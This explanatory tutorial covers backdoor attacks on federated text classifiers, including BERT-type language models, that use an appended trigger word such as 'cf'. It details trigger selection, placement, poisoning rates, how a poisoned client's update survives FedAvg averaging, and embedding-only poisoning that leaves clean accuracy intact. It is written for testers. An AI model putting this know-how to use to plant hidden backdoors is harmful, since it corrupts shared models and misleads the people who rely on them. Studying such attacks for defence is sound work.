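# Backdoor attacks on federated sentiment classifiers using a word appended to the text

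## How an appended word can control a federated sentiment classifier

Federated learning lets many devices or organisations train one shared model without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a server, which combines the contributions. Companies can use it to build a sentiment classifier, which labels texts such as film reviews as positive or negative. Because the training text stays with the clients, nobody can inspect all of it, so an attacker can plant a hidden rule in the shared model.

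*Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates such a rule with a sentence from SST-2, a public collection of short film reviews. The sentence praises the "mesmerizing performances" of a film's lead actors, and its correct label is positive. The attacker adds only the letters "cf" after the full stop and changes the label to negative. A classifier that has learned the attacker's rule still labels the original review positive but labels the altered version negative. It also labels any other positive review negative if "cf" is added to the end. Someone who tries the classifier on ordinary reviews will notice nothing wrong.

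### From text to label

Before a sentiment classifier can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, write these vectors as the rows of a matrix $W_E \in \mathbb{R}^{v \times h}$, where $v$ is the size of the vocabulary and $h$ is the length of each vector. The model looks up the row for each token, and its further layers combine these rows into a single vector for the whole text. The last layer turns that vector into a score for each label, and the model predicts the label with the highest score.

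Classifiers differ in how they condense the sequence into a summary vector. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, attacked a classifier that represents each word as 100 numbers and feeds them to an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a running state. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used BERT, a language model that adjusts every token's vector based on the others and uses the vector of one special marker token to represent the sentence. In both designs, a word added at the end feeds into the summary vector, and training can make its contribution outweigh everything before it. A rare string such as "cf" works well because honest clients almost never train on it, so they have few chances to undo what the attacker has taught the model about it.

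### One federated round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard combining rule, federated averaging or FedAvg. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of clients, $S_t$, and sends them the current shared model, whose weights are $w_t$.
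2. Each selected client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ texts. It goes through them in small batches, once or several times, and after each batch shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
3. The client sends its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server, or equivalently its update, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

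The last step is the FedAvg formula:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{m_t}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad m_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

The sum runs over the selected clients only. Early versions of the paper summed over all clients, an error that McMahan and colleagues later corrected, and anyone who builds a simulation from an old copy should check this line. Because the fractions $n_k/m_t$ add up to one, the same rule also reads

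$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{m_t}\, \Delta_k$$

which makes the influence of a single client easy to see: the server adds that client's update to the shared model, scaled by the client's share of the round's data. Li and colleagues simulated one system of 100 clients, of which the server picks 15 in each of 50 rounds, and another of 10 clients that all take part every time. If all clients hold equally many reviews, a poisoned client in the large system has a weight of one fifteenth, and only in the seven or eight rounds for which the server can be expected to pick it. In the small system it has a weight of one tenth in every round.

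Some experiments change the last step of plain FedAvg. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, multiply the summed updates by a server learning rate, and with a low rate the shared model moves only part of the way towards the clients' average. Yoo and Kwak's main tests use FedOPT, in which the server treats the average update as a gradient and passes it to an optimiser such as Adam. Attack results from these systems therefore cannot be assumed to hold for plain FedAvg without a new test.

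Averaging the weights of separately trained networks works poorly unless the networks started from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random weights, the result was bad. When both had started from the same weights, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone, although each had trained on only 600 images. FedAvg depends on this common start, so in every round the server sends the shared model, including anything hidden in it, to every client it selects.

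Client datasets also differ. Researchers call them IID when all come from the same distribution and non-IID when they do not, as when one client holds mostly complaints and another mostly praise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that local models trained on non-IID data drift well away from the shared model and that averaging balances them out. Because updates from honest clients vary considerably, an unusual update is somewhat harder to detect. The server may also have no access to individual updates, since secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy, reveals only their combination.

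### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model output a label chosen by the attacker (the target label) when the input contains a particular feature (the trigger). In the film example, the target label is negative and the trigger is "cf" at the end of the text, which makes it a suffix trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set out two conditions for the attacker to meet. The model must be accurate enough on the user's validation data, which the attacker has never seen, for the user to accept it. It must also give a different answer from an honestly trained model on inputs with the trigger. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) applies both aims to federated learning and treats them as objectives that the attacker optimises together.

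Each aim has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test texts that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered texts from other classes that receive the target label, which for a negative target means

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered positive reviews labelled negative}}{\text{all triggered positive reviews}}$$

The attack success rate is the share of positive reviews that the model labels negative when "cf" is appended. Kurita and colleagues call this ratio the "label flip rate". It excludes negative reviews because a sound classifier labels them negative anyway. Suppose an unpoisoned model has a clean accuracy of 90%, correctly labeling 450 of 500 positive reviews and 450 of 500 negative ones, and "cf" has no effect on it. Appending "cf" to all 1,000 reviews and counting the negative labels would give a success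 rate of 50%, even though there was no attack. Counting only the positive reviews gives 10%, which is the model's ordinary error rate on them. A success rate therefore means little without the same figure from an unpoisoned model.

Label flipping is a cruder attack in which the attacker relabels positive training reviews as negative without adding a trigger, so the damage appears on ordinary reviews and clean accuracy falls. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on collaborative training in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues expected a validation set to reveal the problem before anyone used such a model. In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) make the same comparison and add that a validation set is of little use against backdoors. Backdoor attackers aim to keep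 clean accuracy high, so a tester cannot treat high clean accuracy as a sign of safety.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves training alone and searches for a change to the input that makes a finished, unpoisoned model err. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that adversarial examples exploit the existing boundaries between a model's classes, whereas a backdoor moves those boundaries. They also object that an attacker who has to insert a trigger must both poison the model and edit the input, while an adversarial example needs only the edit. They were discussing pixel patterns in images, but the objection applies equally to an appended word. Li, Jiang and colleagues partly answer it by pointing out that the search for an adversarial example usually takes many queries to the model, while the owner of a backdoor knows the trigger in advance and can use it at once on any text. This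 answer is weaker against universal adversarial changes, which also work on many inputs. A tester can distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example by appending "cf" to the same reviews and running them through an unpoisoned model. If the labels flip there as well, the word exploits an ordinary weakness and there is no need to suppose a backdoor.

### Three points of entry

Before simulating an attack, a tester has to decide how much the attacker controls. The least demanding assumption is that the attacker can get false training data into a client's dataset, in this case positive reviews that end in "cf" and are labeled negative. The client trains on them without knowing they are poisoned, and the attacker does not control the training software, the update or the server. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), which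 studies language models that learn to follow instructions, lists user-generated, crowd-sourced and third-party data as possible sources of poisoned data. Dai and Chen tested such an attacker on a model with a single central training set. The attacker knew nothing about the model's design or training algorithm, and achieved a success rate of around 95% with poisoned samples amounting to 1% of the training set. That figure does not predict the success rate in a federated system, because the server averages the poisoned client's update with those of honest clients.

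An attacker who fully controls a client, for instance through malware on a phone, can do much more. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that this attacker controls the client's data, training procedure and settings, can alter the finished weights before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker does not control the server's combining rule or the training of honest clients. Yoo and Kwak's method requires this level of access because their malicious client first trains normally and then adjusts only the embedding of the trigger word. An attack's name does not always show which attacker a paper simulated. Li and colleagues describe the classic federated backdoor as one that fully compromises a client, but in their own comparison the poisoned client trains on false data and sends its weights without enlarging them. For a tester, that comparison belongs with the false-data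 attacks.

The attacker can also tamper with the starting model, without controlling any client. Kurita and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes poisoned weights as if they were a copy of a standard pre-trained model. The backdoor survives when a user trains the model further on clean data. The attacker does not know the user's learning rate or optimiser, but needs either the user's training data or a public dataset for a similar task. In Li and colleagues' version, the server asks a compromised language model to write synthetic reviews, some with the trigger and the false label, and trains its starting classifier on them. Every client then receives the backdoor in the first round and trains honestly on clean reviews. Checks for unusual clients therefore find none, but the backdoor has to survive the clients' training.

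None of these routes adds the word to a review at test time. Ordinary users do not end their reviews with "cf", so the attacker or an accomplice has to append it before the text reaches the finished classifier. Someone who planted false training reviews through a public review form can use the same form again. Someone who controls a phone can add the word only to texts submitted from that phone. The publisher of a tampered starting model may have no link to the service and needs a way to send it text. The negative target limits the threat further, since an attacker who only wants to register a negative opinion can write a negative review. The backdoor is worth the effort when the attacker can add a word to other people's texts, or wants a text that human readers take as praise and the classifier counts as a complaint.

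Other triggers work without an attacker altering the input. The semantic backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues respond to naturally occurring features, such as a car's colour or the opening of a sentence, so innocent users can set them off. The 2026 study of instruction tuning gives common adverbs such as "Firstly" as an example.

### From image patches to an appended word

Research on these attacks began with images. In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained a network to mistake a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed-limit sign, while losing less than 1% accuracy on clean images. In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues brought backdoors to federated learning, with an image classifier and a model that predicts the next word a user will type. A year later Dai and Chen attacked sentiment classification by inserting a harmless sentence about having watched a 3D film at random places in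 negative reviews, so that the model would label them positive. In 2020 Kurita and colleagues used five rare letter pairs as triggers, including "cf", also with a positive target. Yoo and Kwak combined word triggers with federated text classifiers in 2022, and said they were the first to show that such triggers could work there on any input. For sentiment, they placed the word at random positions. In 2023 Li and colleagues tested the combination in the opening example, with "cf" at the end, a negative target and FedAvg. Later work has not settled on that design. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks, includes sentiment analysis, but its experiments put a whole trigger sentence at the start of a tweet and use a positive target.

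## Choosing the trigger word and its position

A tester simulating the attack must choose a trigger word and its position before poisoning any data. Both choices affect the success rate, so a failed attack may mean only that the tester chose a poor word or position. Published experiments broadly agree that rare words work best, but they conflict on position, partly because they used different kinds of network.

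### Rare and common words

A rare trigger word such as "cf" appears in almost no honest text, so it largely avoids two problems that a common word causes for the attacker. Honest reviews that contain a common word can activate the backdoor by accident, which lowers clean accuracy. Honest training examples also pair the word with correct labels, which weakens the link between the word and the attacker's label. However, people who read the text are less likely to notice a common word.

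Accidental activation can lower accuracy on clean text. Suppose a trigger word occurs in 50 positive and 50 negative reviews in an ordinary test set of 1,000, and an unpoisoned classifier labels 45 of each 50 correctly. If the backdoor turns the label negative 94% of the time wherever the word appears, only 3 of the 50 positive reviews keep the right label, a loss of 42. All 50 negative reviews are now labeled negative, a gain of 5. Clean accuracy therefore drops by 3.7 percentage points, which an ordinary validation test may reveal. A word found in one review in 10,000 would cause no noticeable drop.

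*BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) measured how the frequency of the trigger word affects backdoor attacks on centrally trained sentiment classifiers. It tested common and rare triggers on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and SST-5, a set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment. Most triggers succeeded close to 100% of the time, and rarer ones did slightly better. The paper also tested a subtler attack, which inserts a word chosen to resemble both its context and a hidden trigger word. Even with "film" as the hidden word, which occurs 1,162 times in SST-5, this attack succeeded more than 95% of the time at the start or end of a text.

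These small differences may understate the effect of frequency. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues added a poisoned copy of every training text, so half of the final training set contained the trigger. With so many poisoned examples, even a common word can become strongly linked to the target label.

The drawback of a common trigger was clearer when Chen and colleagues used a verb tense instead of a word. They first rewrote sentences in the future perfect continuous ("will have been losing"), which reviewers seldom use, and then tried the present perfect, which occurs in 44% of IMDB reviews but only 5.3% of SST-5 reviews. On IMDB, the switch lowered both the success rate and clean accuracy by about 10%. On SST-5, the success rate fell by only 0.5%. Evidently, the attack still works well when the trigger occurs in some clean reviews, but it weakens when the trigger occurs in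 nearly half of them.

The closest federated evidence comes from a Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis, *Exploring the Impact of Single-Character Attacks in Federated Learning Language Classification* (Van der Meulen, 2024). Van der Meulen trained an LSTM on tweets spread over about 2,000 simulated clients, with ten taking part in each round. The 3% of clients that were malicious trained on tweets that contained a single-character trigger and were labelled negative, and they sent their updates without scaling them up. Van der Meulen tested three characters that differed in how often they appeared as a separate word in the original data, namely "ÿ" (never), "Z" (89 times) and "u" (43,568 times). The backdoor worked better with rarer characters.

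Van der Meulen's explanation is that honest clients seldom change what a model has learned about a rare character. If so, frequency would matter more in federated learning than in Chen and colleagues' central training, because honest clients who use "u" keep retraining the model on it. However, the thesis offers evidence from only three characters, and they differ in more than frequency. Many people write "u" for "you", for example, so it already has a meaning. Van der Meulen also notes that earlier research had found triggers at the edge of the data's distribution more effective than triggers outside it. The evidence that "ÿ" works better than "Z" is therefore weaker than the evidence that rare characters generally work better than common ones.

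A tester can estimate how rare a candidate trigger word is without seeing any client's text. Yoo and Kwak looked for two-character tokens with the lowest counts in part of WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose different tokens when they switched from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to a model with another tokeniser. A string that looks rare to a person may be split into common pieces, so the tester should run each candidate through the classifier's own tokeniser.

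Many word-level models replace every string outside their vocabulary with one shared unknown-word token, so an invented trigger becomes indistinguishable from a misspelling or an unusual surname. Chen and colleagues used this behaviour in their character-level attacks, where the model learned to associate the unknown-word token with the target label. To act as a separate rare word, "ÿ" needs its own vocabulary entry.

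Whether a word is rare also depends on the subject. "Cf" is unusual in film reviews, but patients reviewing a clinic may write "CF" for cystic fibrosis, and a model that ignores capitals treats the two alike. Counting how often the word appears in public text from the same field will catch such cases. Every test should include a rare word, because it gives the attack its best chance. If people read the texts before the classifier does, the test should be run again with a common word.

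### A word or a whole sentence

The attacker can also append a sentence. Dai and Chen used "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", a rare combination of ordinary words that looks natural in a film review. Chen and colleagues compared fixed words with a fixed sentence, "practice makes perfect", and both came close to 100% success in most settings. Their results give little reason to prefer one for its success rate alone.

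A trigger phrase can lose much of its effect when part of it is missing. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested this on FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow written instructions. They added "tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive training reviews from SST-2 without changing the labels, so the model learned to connect the phrase with a positive answer. At test time, adding the full phrase to the end of negative reviews produced a positive answer in 99.23% of cases, compared with 20.94% for "seriously" alone. A model fine-tuned without poisoning gave a positive answer to 9.87% of negative reviews that ended in the full phrase.

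Honest users are therefore unlikely to activate a sentence backdoor by writing one of its words, and a tester who tries suspicious words one at a time can miss it. The comparison with an unpoisoned model also matters more with a sentence trigger, because a sentence can carry more sentiment of its own than "cf" can.

Federated training may favour a longer trigger made of rare words. Yoo and Kwak inserted one, two or three rare tokens and found that more tokens helped the backdoor withstand the averaging of updates. In central training, one token already gave a success rate near 100%, so the benefit of adding more would not have been visible. Their method is hard to apply to a trigger that is an everyday sentence, because changing the embeddings of "I" and "movie" would affect many ordinary reviews. An attacker using such a sentence would have to teach the model to recognise the combination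 of words, for example through false training data.

### Where the trigger stands

Chen and colleagues tested three trigger positions with an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, 10% of them poisoned. They changed one to three characters in the first, middle or last word of each text. Because this edits an existing word instead of appending one, it only approximates a suffix trigger. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

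| Edited word | One character changed | Two characters changed | Three characters changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 82.2% / 89.5% | 87.2% / 90.8% | 88.7% / 100% |
| Middle | 84.9% / 71.8% | 84.5% / 93.1% | 86.9% / 99.6% |
| Last | 87.7% / 100% | 88.3% / 99.9% | 88.4% / 100% |

When the attacker changed one character, changing the last word clearly worked best on both measures. With three changed characters, success rates were almost equal across positions, so position mattered most when the trigger was weak. The first and middle words swapped ranks when two characters changed instead of one, but the table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so their order deserves little weight.

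Another of their attacks replaced a word with one of its rarest near-synonyms. Replacements at the end of the text again had the highest success rate, but they were also much rarer on average than those elsewhere, so the result may reflect word frequency as well as position. A tester can isolate the effect of position by using the same word and changing only where it appears.

Position hardly mattered in Chen and colleagues' tests of BERT on SST-5. The attack that edited a character had a 100% success rate at all three positions, and the attack with a hidden trigger word came close. However, SST-5 reviews are single sentences, so their first and last words are close together. The result does not show that a suffix would work equally well after several paragraphs.

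Raghuram and colleagues' experiments with FLAN-T5 show a sharper difference between placing the trigger phrase at either end of a text and placing it in the interior. They trained the model on poisoned SST-2 reviews and tested it on four datasets. The table gives the attack's success rate when the phrase had the same kind of position in training and testing.

| Position | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
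|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| End | 99.23% | 72.94% | 84.97% | 77.47% |
| Start | 93.21% | 67.08% | 59.92% | 83.35% |
| After the tenth word | 84.87% | 40.59% | 38.42% | 33.64% |
| Random | 63.82% | 16.78% | 13.06% | 16.17% |

Placing the trigger at the start or end of the text worked better than either interior position on every dataset. The end did not always work better than the start, which was more effective on Amazon reviews. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that a phrase inserted at random into a sentence interrupts its meaning, which may weaken the backdoor.

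A model trained with the trigger phrase at the end of reviews still gave the attacker's answer for 67.87% of SST-2 reviews when the phrase was moved to the start in testing, but for only 25.74% of IMDB reviews. The model's response therefore depended partly on the phrase's position. A model trained with the phrase at the start gave the attacker's answer for 91.56% of SST-2 reviews and 39.66% of IMDB reviews when the phrase was at the end. Testing with the phrase at the end can therefore detect a backdoor trained with it at the start, but a low success rate does not rule one out.

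Yoo and Kwak compared trigger positions in federated experiments with DistilBERT, counting the rounds in which the backdoor stayed above a chosen level of success over three random seeds. Tokens fixed at the very beginning of the text, or five tokens in, worked best. Success declined as the trigger moved further from the start, and a narrow range of positions worked better than a wide one. They do not name the dataset for this comparison, but its 50 rounds match their runs on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of discussion posts sorted by topic. The advantage of early positions may therefore not carry over to sentiment classifiers.

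More recent work gives some support for placing the trigger at either the beginning or the end. In *Trigger Where It Hurts*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2025) estimated how sensitive language models are to individual tokens and found higher scores near the beginning and end of sentences for BERT classifiers. Their score reflects how much removing a token changes a text's fluency and meaning, but does not measure how well one fixed trigger works at different positions.

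### How the network may explain the conflict

None of these experiments changed the network while holding the trigger, data and training method constant. Chen and colleagues, for example, used an LSTM on IMDB and BERT on SST-5, so both the network and the review length changed. The explanations below are inferences from how the networks work.

An LSTM passes a memory from word to word. Dai and Chen give its update in a form that amounts to

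$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the memory after word $t$, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content computed from that word and the previous state. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much old content survives and how much new content enters. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Applying the rule repeatedly, from an empty memory to the last word $T$, gives

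$$c_T = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left(\prod_{t=k+1}^{T} f_t\right) \odot i_k \odot \tilde{c}_k$$

The product in brackets is the fraction of word $k$'s content that remains after the later words. If every forget gate $f_t$ equals 0.99, content followed by 200 more words keeps about 13% of its original size, while content from the last word keeps all of it. A classifier that uses the last hidden state, which the LSTM computes from this memory, should therefore respond readily to a suffix.

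This account fits the strong results for the last word on IMDB, but it does not explain why the first word beat the middle word when only one character changed. Dai and Chen used a bidirectional LSTM, which also processes the text backwards, so it can favour the first word too. Chen and colleagues describe their network only as a standard LSTM, so the reason for their first-word result remains unclear.

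A transformer such as BERT has no such chain. Its attention mechanism gives each token $j$ a score $s_j$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}}$$

The marker token that represents the whole text can attend directly to any of the $n$ tokens. In a single attention step where all the other tokens have equal scores, the trigger's score must exceed theirs by $\ln(n-1)$ for it to receive half of the total weight. That lead is about 2.9 in a text of 20 tokens and 6.2 in one of 500. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the text and does not depend on the trigger's distance from the end.

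BERT and DistilBERT add a vector to each token that depends on the token's position, counted from the start of the text. A word at the beginning always receives the same position vector, while the vector for a suffix varies with the length of the review, because the suffix may be the 12th token in one review and the 300th in another.

Yoo and Kwak's attacker changes only the trigger word's embedding, which must work with the position vector for every place the word appears. This could explain why fixed early positions and narrow ranges did well. Yoo and Kwak tentatively suggest another reason, which is that an influential embedding is harder to train when it is further from the marker token at the start. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Raghuram and colleagues, poisoned examples could also change the attention weights, which gave the model more ways to learn a suffix. The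 FLAN-T5 prompts may also have helped, because the phrase at the end of a review always came directly before the same question, "Is this review positive or negative?"

A convolutional text classifier slides small filters over groups of neighbouring words. If it uses max pooling, it keeps only each filter's strongest response, regardless of where in the text that response occurs, so a trigger should work about equally well at most positions. The last word may fall within fewer groups unless the software adds blank tokens after it. If the classifier averages the responses instead, a single trigger has less effect in longer texts, whatever its position.

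Given these differences, a test of a suffix backdoor should start by training and testing with the word at the end, since that is the threat in question. The tester can then place the same word at the beginning, inside and at the end of the same held-out reviews. If the backdoor works only when the word is at the end, the results support a narrower conclusion than if it works wherever the word appears.

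### When a long review loses its suffix

Many classifiers accept only a fixed number of tokens and discard the rest. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, used a limit of 128 in their classification experiments. A BERT model reserves two of those places for marker tokens, leaving 126 for the text. If a tester appends "cf" to a 300-token review, the trigger becomes token 301. Software that cuts from the end keeps only the first 126 tokens, so the model receives the same input with or without the trigger.

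Suppose a backdoored classifier labels 98% of positive reviews negative when "cf" reaches it and 10% otherwise. If a tester appends "cf" to 1,000 positive reviews of 300 tokens each and truncation removes it from all of them, the classifier would label 100 negative, a success rate of 10%. An unpoisoned classifier with the same ordinary error rate would give the same result, so the tester would wrongly report that the model was safe. If 300 of the reviews were short enough to keep the trigger, the classifier would label 294 of those and 70 of the others negative, a success rate of 36.4%. The tester might then conclude that the backdoor was weak, even though it works on 98% of the reviews that keep the trigger.

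Truncation can also spoil the simulated attack during training. When the tester appends "cf" to a long positive review and labels it negative, truncation removes the trigger before the model sees it, leaving an ordinary positive review with the wrong label. Enough of these reviews would lower clean accuracy without teaching the model anything about "cf", and the tester might conclude that the system resists backdoors.

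Truncation can cut off the last few words of a sentence trigger and leave the rest. Raghuram and colleagues' results with "seriously" alone suggest that the remaining words may not activate the backdoor, although they removed words deliberately and did not test truncation.

Dai and Chen avoided very long inputs by keeping only IMDB reviews with a length under 500. Another remedy is to shorten each review to leave room for the trigger before appending it. In either case, the tester should inspect the final token sequences in both training and test data. Some preprocessing software cuts text from the front, which preserves a suffix but removes a prefix.

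Testers can check whether the model contains a backdoor by shortening reviews before appending the trigger word. They should also test unshortened reviews and report those results separately, because whether an attacker can use the backdoor on long reviews depends on how the deployed system truncates text. A service that drops everything after 126 tokens is still vulnerable when the review is short enough for the trigger to fit.

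## How one client's poisoned text changes the shared model

In the simplest simulated attack, the tester poisons one client's training text and changes nothing else. The shared model acquires the backdoor if the client's model learns the suffix strongly enough that its effect remains after averaging.

### Building the poisoned dataset

The tester divides a public set of reviews among the simulated clients and chooses one client to poison. The tester then copies some of that client's positive reviews, appends "cf" to each copy and changes the copy's label to negative. The originals keep their correct labels. The tester doesn't need to copy negative reviews, because they already have the target label.

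Suppose each client holds 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and the tester adds 100 poisoned copies to one client's data. That client now trains on 1,100 texts, so its poisoning rate is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The copies also raise its weight in FedAvg's average, from 10% to 10.9% if there are ten clients. *BackFed* avoids this by giving all clients equal weight, which also stops a malicious client from gaining influence by exaggerating its dataset size. A tester who wants to keep FedAvg's usual weights can remove 100 of the poisoned client's original reviews.

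The suffix should be added to the raw review, before cleaning or tokenisation, because a real attacker can only change the raw text. *BackFed* reports that most attack implementations it examined made the equivalent mistake with images by adding the trigger after preprocessing.

Published poisoning rates differ widely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 5 triggered images in each batch of 64 when they tested a pixel trigger. In its sentiment experiment, *BackFed* poisoned every text that the malicious clients trained on. These rates cover only the poisoned client's data, so 9% at one client in ten is about 1% of all the training text.

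### The combined loss

During training, the client changes its model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. With a mixed dataset, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(w) + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights and $p$ for the poisoning rate. The clean loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the average error on ordinary reviews with their true labels. The backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the average error on reviews that end in "cf", with negative as the correct label. Ordinary training on the mixed dataset minimises this sum, so the client's software needs no modification.

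The clean loss keeps the model from giving the attacker's label to everything. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw this problem with their pixel trigger, whose target label was "bird". The attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images in training, because with fewer the model overfitted and classified most images as birds. The malicious clients in *BackFed*'s sentiment test had no clean loss, since $p$ was 1, yet the shared model's accuracy on ordinary text was largely unaffected. This is probably because the model had already trained for 2,000 rounds without an attacker and honest clients kept training it on correct labels.

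The clean part of the attacker's objective can instead measure how far the altered model's outputs on clean text differ from the original model's, as in the general backdoor objective in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021). Training to reduce this difference pushes the altered model towards the original's behaviour on clean text, including its mistakes.

### Why the model learns the suffix as a shortcut

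Each poisoned copy differs from its original only in the suffix, but the two have opposite labels. A model that ignores "cf" cannot get both right. Suppose a classifier gives a review the score $s$, where a positive score means a positive label, and "cf" adds an amount $c$ to that score. With the standard logistic loss, the error on the original and its poisoned copy together is

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-s}\right) + \ln\left(1+e^{\,s+c}\right)$$

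If $c$ is 0, this sum is at least $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39, and it reaches that minimum only when $s$ is 0 and the model rates positive and negative as equally likely. If the model instead scores the review at +3 and gives "cf" a value of −8, the sum drops to about 0.06. Learning the suffix therefore lowers the error much more than changing only the review's score.

The model also learns "cf" easily because every poisoned copy contains it and pushes its value down. Only the copies that contain an ordinary word such as "riveted" push that word's value down, and the clean reviews push it back up. Researchers call a feature like "cf" a shortcut because the model can use it without any information about the film.

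The shortcut is strongest when the trigger word is rare in honest reviews. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) likewise found higher attack success rates for trigger words that were rare in the original dataset.

### A toy example with ten clients

A very simple classifier shows what averaging does to the shortcut. It gives each word one weight and labels a review positive if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. One positive review scores +3, and "cf" starts with a weight of 0.

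Ten clients with equally large datasets take part in every round. The poisoned client always trains the weight of "cf" to −8. The other nine never see the word, so they return its weight unchanged. If the shared weight after $k$ rounds is $c_k$, the server's next average is

$$c_{k+1} = \frac{9c_k + (-8)}{10} = 0.9\,c_k - 0.8$$

Starting from $c_0 = 0$, this gives

$$c_k = -8\left(1 - 0.9^k\right)$$

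| Round | Shared weight of "cf" | Score of the review with "cf" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.00 | +3.00 |
| 1 | −0.80 | +2.20 |
| 2 | −1.52 | +1.48 |
| 3 | −2.17 | +0.83 |
| 4 | −2.75 | +0.25 |
| 5 | −3.28 | −0.28 |

The model's classification of the review with "cf" appended flips to negative in round 5. Averaging removes nine tenths of the poisoned client's change in each round, but nothing reverses the remaining tenth, so the changes accumulate. The score without "cf" stays at +3 throughout.

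More enthusiastic reviews take longer to flip. A review that scores +6 flips in round 14, and one that scores +9 never flips, because the weight of "cf" cannot fall below −8. In a simulation with many reviews, the attack success rate would climb gradually, and a tester who stopped after four rounds might miss a backdoor that was still growing.

In this example, the attack fails if the trigger is a common word. Suppose all nine honest clients use the word in ordinary reviews, and their training resets its weight to 0 in every round. The average is then $(9 \times 0 - 8)/10 = -0.8$ after every round, so the review with the trigger stays at +2.2 and is still classified as positive.

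Even a few honest clients whose data contains the trigger word can slow or stop the attack. If one of the nine honest clients resets the weight and the other eight leave it alone, the rule becomes $c_{k+1} = 0.8\,c_k - 0.8$. The weight approaches −4, and the review flips in round 7 instead of round 5. If two of them reset it, the weight approaches −2.67 and the review stays positive. A realistic simulation must therefore include the trigger word in the honest clients' data about as often as it would appear in the real system.

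Li and colleagues' ten-client system closely resembles this example. With one client poisoned, the backdoor had a 100% success rate, although the model labeled as many as 42% of the triggered reviews negative even without an attack.

### What the toy example leaves out

The toy classifier gives "cf" the same effect in every review. In an LSTM or a transformer, the effect depends on context because the model combines the word with the text around it. The same embedding for "cf" might turn a short, mildly positive sentence negative and have little effect on a long, enthusiastic review. Poisoned copies of varied reviews help the client's model learn a rule that works in many contexts.

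A real model also has many layers between the word and the label. Training on poisoned text changes these layers as well as the embedding of "cf", and honest clients change them too. Honest clients' updates can dilute or reverse the poisoned client's changes to these layers, even if those clients have never seen the trigger, and can alter how the layers respond to the trigger's embedding. A backdoor that works in the poisoned client's own model may therefore be weak after averaging, so a tester should record the success rate before and after that step.

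Weight decay is another omission. Many training programs shrink all weights slightly at every step to discourage overfitting, so an honest client may change the embedding of a word it never sees. The effect is usually small. With AdamW, a common optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay setting of 0.01 shrink a weight by one part in two million per step. Larger settings could noticeably weaken a backdoor over many rounds.

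The example also assumes that the client reaches −8 in every round. Real clients take a limited number of training steps, and the updates to the weight of "cf" shrink as the model gets better at the poisoned examples. A client with little data or a low learning rate may stop well short of the weight it needs.

### Poisoning only the trigger's embedding

If honest clients change most of the model but not a rare word's embedding, an attacker can put the whole backdoor into that embedding. Yang and colleagues developed this method for centrally trained models. They searched for a vector for the trigger word that made the model give the target label, and replaced only that word's old vector. The altered model therefore gives exactly the same output as the original on any text without the trigger word, so clean accuracy cannot fall if the test set doesn't contain the word.

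This also lets the attacker work without suitable training data. Training the whole model on unrelated text would damage its performance on reviews, but changing one unused vector does not, so Yang and colleagues could search for the vector using ordinary sentences from Wikipedia. They also rescaled the new vector to the length of the old one to make it less conspicuous. This limits the size of the change, because two vectors of equal length differ by at most twice that length.

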